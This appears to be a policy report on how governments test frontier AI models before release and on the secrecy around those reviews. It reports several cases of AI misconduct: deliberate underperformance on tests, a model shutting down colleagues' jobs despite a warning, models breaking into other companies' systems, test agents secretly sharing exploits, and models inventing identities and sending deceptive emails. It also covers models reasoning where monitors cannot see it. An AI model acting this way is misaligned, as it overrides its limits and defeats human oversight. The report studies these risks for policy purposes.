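A score means little until testers compare it with what people can do. Dyno had already given its problem to 57 leading specialists, and Mythos Preview's average score beat about three-quarters of theirs, but not the best. METR, a non-profit evaluator, compares models with people by measuring how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a range of tasks and defined a model's "time horizon" as the time people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

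Testers also try to get the best performance out of the model, a process they call elicitation. They give it tools, study its failures, rewrite their instructions and sometimes train it further on the skill being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to match this effort to the resources of likely attackers, but notes that the company gives little detail about those resources.

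Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with the standard supporting software and 427-fold with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of work and a 300-fold one with 40 hours, so changing the software took the same model from just under a day's work to more than a week's. Its result with the experimental software also beat the 399-fold speed-up that Mythos Preview achieved with the standard software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a similar METR finding that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks.

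Finally, testers need a version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do. Anthropic included a version that did not refuse in its biology tests, and reported the highest score that any version achieved. Realistic tests also carry risks. The agents in the AI Security Institute's August incident had internet access because real attackers would have it.

### Why a score is only a minimum

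A model that breaks into a test network has proved that it can. A model that fails may lack the ability, or its testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts. If a model has a chance $q$ of succeeding each time, the probability that testers see no success in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, all ten attempts in a test would fail 82 percent of the time. Testers would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 20 successes.

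Outside testers of Mythos Preview found that its hacking performance was still improving when they reached their limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic describes their results as lower bounds. The details of a task can also hide an ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better at attacking the Firefox browser after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws from the test. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the model had kept trying and failing to exploit those flaws, and that it explored others once they were gone.

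A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that behavioural tests can establish the minimum a model can do, but not the maximum unless the model cooperates. A model that can make every distinction its evaluator makes could behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. This is a practical concern because models sometimes recognise tests, although recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is underperforming on it.

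*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their results as lower bounds on a model's capabilities and explain how they got them. Governments could do the same when they pass results on. Telling a network defender that a model "failed ten attempts with these tools" is more useful and more honest than saying it "cannot do this".

### Running out of tests

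Many of the tests that once separated strong models from weak ones no longer do. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 puzzles from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and it solved all of them on every attempt. It also passed nearly all the thresholds in Anthropic's automated research tests. Failing those tests used to be evidence that a model could not greatly speed up AI research, so Anthropic has lost one way to rule out that danger.

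Anthropic relied more on judgement. It concluded, mainly from what its staff had seen in their daily work, that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its supporting software. Anthropic did not discuss the answers with the staff, but suspected that these numbers would fall if it did. It was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Impressions formed over weeks inside a company are also harder for a government official to check than the result of a puzzle, which the official can rerun.

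Anthropic also admitted that it found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and trust the model's written reasoning too much. It was not confident it had found them all. The system card also describes a separate software bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. Anthropic reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6 and did not change its conclusions, but an agency with 30 days might not have had time to find the bug.

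METR has had to write harder tasks as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. If a team took six months to build such a test, time horizons would more than triple over that period at the current rate.

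Measurements become very imprecise near the top of a test's range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. METR's estimate of the pace of progress is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But a consistent error in the measured times people take to complete the tasks, as large as the normal difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that equals about four months of progress, which is the same length as some of the lead times governments hope to gain.

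### Less visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which helps testers work out why a model failed. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning when it tested the model before its 2025 release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

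Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the UK institute's tests of unreleased models, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about six minutes.

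AISI does not think other methods can yet fully replace visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to get harder. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in basic training make models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. Neither finding proves that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, but testers now have less reason to accept a model's failure on a test as genuine when its written reasoning looks innocent.

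### What each side knows

An agency usually sees a model near the end of its development, which the company has watched throughout. The table compares a developer with an agency that has a 30-day preview.

| | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model | Snapshots throughout training | Usually one or two late versions |
| Experience of using it | Weeks or months of daily work by many employees | Up to 30 days of planned tests |
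| Knowledge of attackers | Public research and misuse of its own products | The same public research, plus classified intelligence |
| Other models for comparison | Its own, and rivals' public models | Unreleased models from several companies, if they cooperate |
| Interest in the result | Sales, reputation and avoiding restrictions | Security, and sometimes politics |

Anthropic realised how recklessly early versions of Mythos Preview could act only after staff began using the model, because its automated tests imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it shut down every similar job, including other people's, despite a specific warning to be careful.

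Experience also corrected some overestimates. In the first weeks, Anthropic's staff credited the model with several major research contributions. The company investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. An agency would have overestimated the model if it had received only the early reports, and could have missed the model's recklessness if it had received only the early test results.

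Longer access helps but does not settle every question. METR spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An agency with a 30-day preview would have more of these doubts.

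The NSA's main advantage is its knowledge of attackers. It can judge whether a model's hacking skills exceed those a foreign intelligence service already has, and which networks that service is trying to enter. A company cannot learn either from its own tests. An agency that tests models from several developers can also tell whether a new skill is unique to one model or part of a general advance.

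Computing power is easier to arrange, because a developer can run the model on its own machines while officials control the test. But someone has to pay for enough attempts, or the result will mostly reflect the budget rather than what the model can do. The US government may be shortest of skilled staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI in November as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

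An agency can make up for some of its inexperience by asking good questions. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Officials could ask whether any employee had got better results than the testers and how scores had changed between snapshots of the model, though they would still depend on the company to answer honestly.

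### What if the company exaggerates?

Testing is a good way to catch exaggeration, because if a developer says its model can break into a network, officials can ask to see it do so. In April, the UK institute's tests confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview's hacking skills and also found limits. Understatement is harder to catch, because testers have to find an ability that nobody has told them about.

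Even an honestly reported test result can overstate what a model will do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark, rather than METR's direct measurements, with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Ordinary office work is often vaguer than benchmark tasks. Hacking is closer to a benchmark, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked. Officials should therefore discount a high score less for hacking than for a task like planning a military campaign.

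Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research are harder to check. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. No short demonstration could settle the disagreement, because it depends on how fast progress would have been without AI.

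### What if the test misses something?

A false all-clear could do more harm than no test at all. A software company might postpone repairs, or officials might let a model spread more widely than they would have if they had stayed unsure. The size of the danger depends on how many decisive capabilities the test detects. With the symbols from the earlier false-alarm example, the probability that a model has a decisive capability despite a clean result is

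$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

If $p$ stays at 5 percent and the false-alarm rate $f$ at 20 percent, a clean result from a test that detects 90 percent of decisive capabilities reduces the risk from 5 percent to 0.7 percent. If the test detects only half, the risk falls only to 3.2 percent. An official who mistakes the weaker test for the stronger one would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of almost five. The detection rate $d$ may fall unnoticed as models outgrow old tests.

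Agencies can reduce this danger by not certifying models as safe, a policy the UK institute already follows. If they instead report the highest score, the number of attempts and the tools used, defenders have no reason to stop preparing.

Joint tests would also help. If two teams each have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden ability, and their errors are independent, they have a 75 percent chance of finding it between them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* also suggests that pushing a model harder may not reveal an ability it is concealing, while a different evaluator may notice what the first one missed. British and American testers both use the institute's Inspect software, so they would need different tasks and methods to get the full benefit.

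Reports on a model's internal use can reveal abilities that both testing teams miss. If employees discover a new ability in the seventh week, after a 30-day test has ended, a continuing duty to report would require the company to tell officials. Because the reports depend on the company's honesty and the tests depend on the testers' skill, officials can use each to find errors in the other.

### A worked design for independent assessment

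In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered frontier models and applies it, so no outside expert can catch errors. She proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which do research for government sponsors under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

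The assessor would come between the developer and the agencies that decide. A centre could run the classified test on a version of a new model that has no safeguards, then report the scores and how it got them. Cleared officials would then decide whether the model was covered. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud-computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service but the government decides. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", so that a power company, for example, could tell whether it qualified for early access.

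Having the centres assess models would ease the staff shortage, because they already have secure buildings, technical experts and Pentagon contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that another step would take time and resources. A five-day handover, for example, would take up a sixth of a 30-day preview, so the centres would need to prepare their tests and agree on security rules before a model arrived.

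The centres would be less independent of the government. The Pentagon pays for much of their work and spent part of 2026 fighting Anthropic in court. A centre might hesitate to tell its sponsor that a company the sponsor distrusted was right, or that the NSA's test was poor. The Energy Department also sponsors research centres, including national laboratories with expertise in biology and nuclear weapons. One of them could test the same model separately, and officials could compare the two reports before deciding. After the 30 days, the same assessors could keep reading the developer's reports on internal use, and ask to test the model again if its abilities changed.

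## Does treating this as national security reduce what the public learns?

Under Liu's proposal, independent assessors would report a model's scores to cleared officials, who would not have to tell anyone else. Most arrangements that give governments early notice of AI capabilities work like this. The public may therefore know less about AI than if officials treated it as an ordinary product safety matter.

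### Securitisation

Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for moving an issue from ordinary politics to security politics. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how this happens. Someone with authority presents a problem as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state, and an audience accepts that description. Officials can then take emergency measures that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy, special powers or decisions without public debate. If the audience isn't convinced, the theory counts this as only an attempt at securitisation.

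A government can securitise a real danger, so applying the term to AI policy does not imply that officials are exaggerating. But Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can question the evidence and suggest other remedies.

The events of June 2026 fit the theory fairly well. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from a non-profit that is suing the government, says the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The department used an export-control power it had never used for a similar purpose. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but is concerned that a small group now decides who may use the models, on terms outsiders cannot see.

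The large AI companies have cooperated, but Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

Companies kept quiet about unreleased models long before governments took an interest in them. A confidential briefing about such a model takes nothing away from the public unless it replaces something that people would otherwise have learned. That could happen in four ways:

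- officials classify information they would once have published
- officials use exemptions in records laws to refuse requests for the rest
- companies report to the government in private and publish less
- officials concentrate on cyber and weapons risks and neglect others

### The threshold and the framework

Classification has already hidden one fact that used to be public. Under Biden's 2023 order, anyone could look up how much computing a developer could use before it had to report a model. Under the 2026 order, the threshold depends on a classified test, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model.

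The government has good reasons to hide the test questions. A developer could train a model on them, and the choice of tasks might show foreign spies what the NSA can do or what it fears. Exam boards, which also face the first problem, keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus. The government could similarly publish the kinds of skill it tests and roughly how good a model has to be to qualify.

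In August the White House finished a framework that describes how the voluntary reviews work, and hiding it is harder to justify. Protect Democracy argues that the order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process. Its brief quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the details.

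Outsiders have had to rely on leaks. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing said it did not clearly define either term. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it.

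If these leaks are accurate, they matter greatly to the case for early notice. A government that asks for nearly finished models may learn of a capability months after a company's staff began using it. Limiting employees' access would go well beyond learning what a model can do, because it would interrupt internal deployment for up to 30 days. Members of Congress, researchers and allied governments cannot properly debate either choice without the text.

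### The records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can refuse under several exemptions. On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework, as well as information about Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

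Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus found that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two people involved (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, on behalf of all four defendants, withheld another 30 records in full. The table follows the description in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

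| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, and privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order, cited as the record of the framework's legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

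The national security exemption covers only properly classified material, but in August the unnamed official implied that the framework was unclassified. Someone may have classified it later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusals. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

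Treating AI capabilities as a national security matter explains only part of this secrecy. The government gave at least one ground other than national security for every record, and agencies that regulate medicines or cars also protect trade secrets and legal advice. Developers want some of this protection too. The law firm Jenner & Block's guide for companies, *New AI Executive Order*, calls the order's confidentiality rules critical for developers worried about how far information on their models might spread, including through public disclosure requests.

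But an ordinary regulator publishes the rules it applies. RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when officials may demand documents from AI companies, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. The Act suggests that governments can examine sensitive models without keeping the procedure secret.

Delay can also make records less useful. Tech Policy Press (2026), a news site, stated in a declaration supporting the lawsuit that the secrecy hampers its reporting and that the records' value to readers depends on timing. If a court orders the records released in 2027, they will cover reviews of models that companies have since replaced.

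### Who counts as a trusted partner?

The government has not published the names of the trusted partners that get early access to covered models, or its criteria for choosing them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that this access may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but that companies are confused about who qualifies. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government was among the partners.

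The first withheld message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. Officials were therefore approving customers about five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern the process.

The government says it is withholding the names because they come from confidential customer lists. A public list might also help thieves by showing them which companies to attack for access to a restricted model. Neither reason is conclusive, because in April Anthropic itself named several organisations with access to Mythos Preview, including Apple and Microsoft.

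*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes how officials could abuse the list. They could secretly give the Republican National Committee a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or delay one company's model to help a rival in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, and the paper offers no evidence that either has happened, but under the present rules nobody outside the process could tell if it had.

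CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point less politically. It argues that the public should know who can use frontier capabilities such as hacking and military strategy, because these capabilities could help individuals concentrate power.

Publishing the criteria would settle much of the dispute without revealing any company's customers. A water company could see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could identify the rule it thought officials had misapplied. RUSI also asks what recourse an organisation has if officials put it in the wrong group, and the government has not publicly answered.

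### Do smaller developers lose out?

Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House generally left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed the framework. In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish it. They ranged from the conservative group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning consumer-rights organisation Public Citizen. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security, but argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let them shape the rules in their own favour (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

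Developers that have read the framework can plan their launches around a possible 30-day review and prepare the secure computers that officials want, while other developers have to guess. Smaller companies also worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval.

Open-weight models are outside the framework, however, and Nolan notes that this might help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obligations. So far the evidence of harm consists of complaints and predictions. Nobody has shown that a smaller developer lost a customer or delayed a model because it could not read the framework.

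### Are companies publishing less?

The leading companies' public documents mostly did not become less detailed in 2026, which suggests that private reporting is not replacing publication. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview disclosed the model's reckless behaviour and the company's testing mistakes, while the company was also briefing officials in private. Anthropic published a risk report in August and more test results in November. The same month, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that described weaknesses in its biology tests.

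Companies also disclosed embarrassing incidents. Nolan reports that in August Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to admit that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. At a security conference that week, OpenAI's researchers described how agents testing an unreleased model had left notes for one another in a software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. The researchers traced this behaviour to early May, so the public learned the details about three months later.

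State laws make it harder for companies to stop publishing. California already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January. Companies can't satisfy either law by briefing federal officials privately.

If VandeHei's account is right, the encryption research is the clearest case of companies telling the government first, since the public heard about it months after the NSA did. California's quarterly summaries of internal use go only to officials. But companies did not usually publish such summaries before the law, so it has not taken them away from the public.

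A count of public evaluation reports before and after 2025 would be a better test than these examples, but nobody seems to have published one. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that marks AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But the fall came before the 2026 order, and the researchers changed some of the questions and companies between editions. The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how people use their models. Competition and copyright lawsuits are likelier explanations for much of that secrecy than national security.

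### What do government testers still publish?

The evidence that the public learns less is stronger for the US government's own tests. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and the British institute jointly published results from pre-release tests of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testing agreements had no provisions for public transparency, so publication was voluntary. Since then, CAISI's best-known evaluations have been of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

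In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026), the source for this claim, is a short article on an investment site, so it is weak evidence on its own. But a letter that month from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited a newspaper report that the White House was reining in CAISI. The letter defended public findings because they help other researchers and show how Chinese models compare with American ones.

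CAISI continued to publish at first. In July it released results that included a score for Mythos Preview, and it later published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute. By November, however, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the unit's independence. In the autumn, Scale, which worked with CAISI on chemistry tests, did publish a benchmark from their partnership.

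Britain's experience suggests that security work does not require this silence. The AI Security Institute has kept publishing since it changed its name, including test scores for models with their safeguards off. Nolan reports that it also disclosed failures in its own cyber tests, during which models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

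### Which risks do officials study?

The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift in US policy from AI safety to AI security. It gives building human values into AI systems, under Biden's order, as an example of safety work, and protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security work. Trump's order fits this description because its threshold for covered models is based only on cyber capabilities.

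Rules for the armed forces and intelligence agencies changed too. NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that stressed human rights, civil liberties and privacy, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC. The earlier memorandum came with a published list of prohibited uses and other detailed safeguards. The new one still tells agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law, but EPIC finds little in it about how to do so. In Britain, bias and discrimination were dropped from the AI Safety Institute's remit when it became the AI Security Institute.

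Governments still study how AI systems behave. The British institute published its research on models' written reasoning under the new name, and the White House task force has commissioned work on controlling models. Official attention has moved away from discrimination, privacy and civil rights more than from the danger of losing control of AI. Nobody has counted the studies that governments would otherwise have paid for, so the size of this loss is unknown.

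RUSI also worries that officials who concentrate on the newest models may neglect basic cybersecurity problems such as poor login checks, phishing and insecure software suppliers. The Mythos Preview case supports this worry, because defences against these problems were among the few that organisations could improve within weeks.

### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written a book on the harms of excessive government secrecy, nevertheless argues for more secrecy about some AI models. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that transparency rules cannot protect AI companies from Chinese spies. He would require little public disclosure about low-risk models. Developers of intermediate models would have to be open about safety tests but keep their weights and new algorithms secret. For the most dangerous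 models, he wants a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

Arnold is persuasive about weights and training methods, because a spy who gets them can copy the model. Test scores are much less useful to a spy. Knowing how often Mythos Preview broke into a simulated network does not help anyone build a similar model, though it may encourage a rival to try.

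Hiding a model's capabilities can also weaken defence, because most of the people who have to repair software work outside the government.

Secrecy also makes bad tests harder to detect. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects that the public "can’t scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Her worry is reasonable, since even careful testers make mistakes. The NSA's test may be good, but the public has no basis for judging it.

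### Two tiers of disclosure

CSET proposes that companies publish how they want their models to behave and how they assess and manage risks, with enough evidence for outside experts to reach their own conclusions. It suggests that more sensitive facts, such as some new capabilities and incidents of harm, could go to a government body like CAISI, which would pass them to the agencies that need them. CSET accepts that the government may want to keep rivals uncertain about new capabilities for a while, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust between countries and would prevent civil society from responding.

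A simple arrangement would give the public the findings and the government the methods. The table applies this to Mythos Preview. Anthropic and the British institute published much of what is in the middle column, so the arrangement is workable.

| Subject | Public tier | Government tier |
|---|---|---|
| The model's existence | That it exists, and when staff began using it | The same facts from the first day of internal use, plus later jumps in ability |
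| Hacking tests | Scores, number of attempts and known limits, such as three successes in ten on the simulated network | Full records of the attempts, the tools used and any classified tasks |
| Software flaws | How many, how severe, and how many now have patches | Technical details and working exploits, shared with the software's maintainers |
| Biology tests | That Anthropic could not confidently rule out significant help with known weapons | The dangerous answers that specialists obtained |
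| Early access | Criteria, number of partners by sector, and names where partners agree | The full list and records of use |
| Security failures | That unauthorised users gained access | How they got in, until the company has closed the gap |

Maintainers need the details of flaws in their own programs, so the government tier cannot be limited to officials. The public tier needs a deadline that does not depend on the model's release, because a company might keep the model for itself. For example, the company could publish a summary within six months of notifying the government, unless officials gave a specific reason for delay.

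Publishing findings without the methods behind them has a serious weakness, because outsiders can't easily check the findings. Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine the secret material and publish their opinion of it. METR did something similar when it studied confidential evidence about AI research at Anthropic and published a redacted report. Officials could also release old test questions once they had become too easy for current models, so outsiders could at least judge the quality of past tests.

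Most of this secrecy should be temporary. A government could publish what it knows about a capability after a period of confidentiality, as researchers do with software flaws. That period could end once hostile actors can get an equivalent model elsewhere. By September, anyone could download a Chinese model that built exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so keeping Mythos Preview's capabilities secret would have protected very little by then. Exploits for unpatched flaws would still have needed protection.
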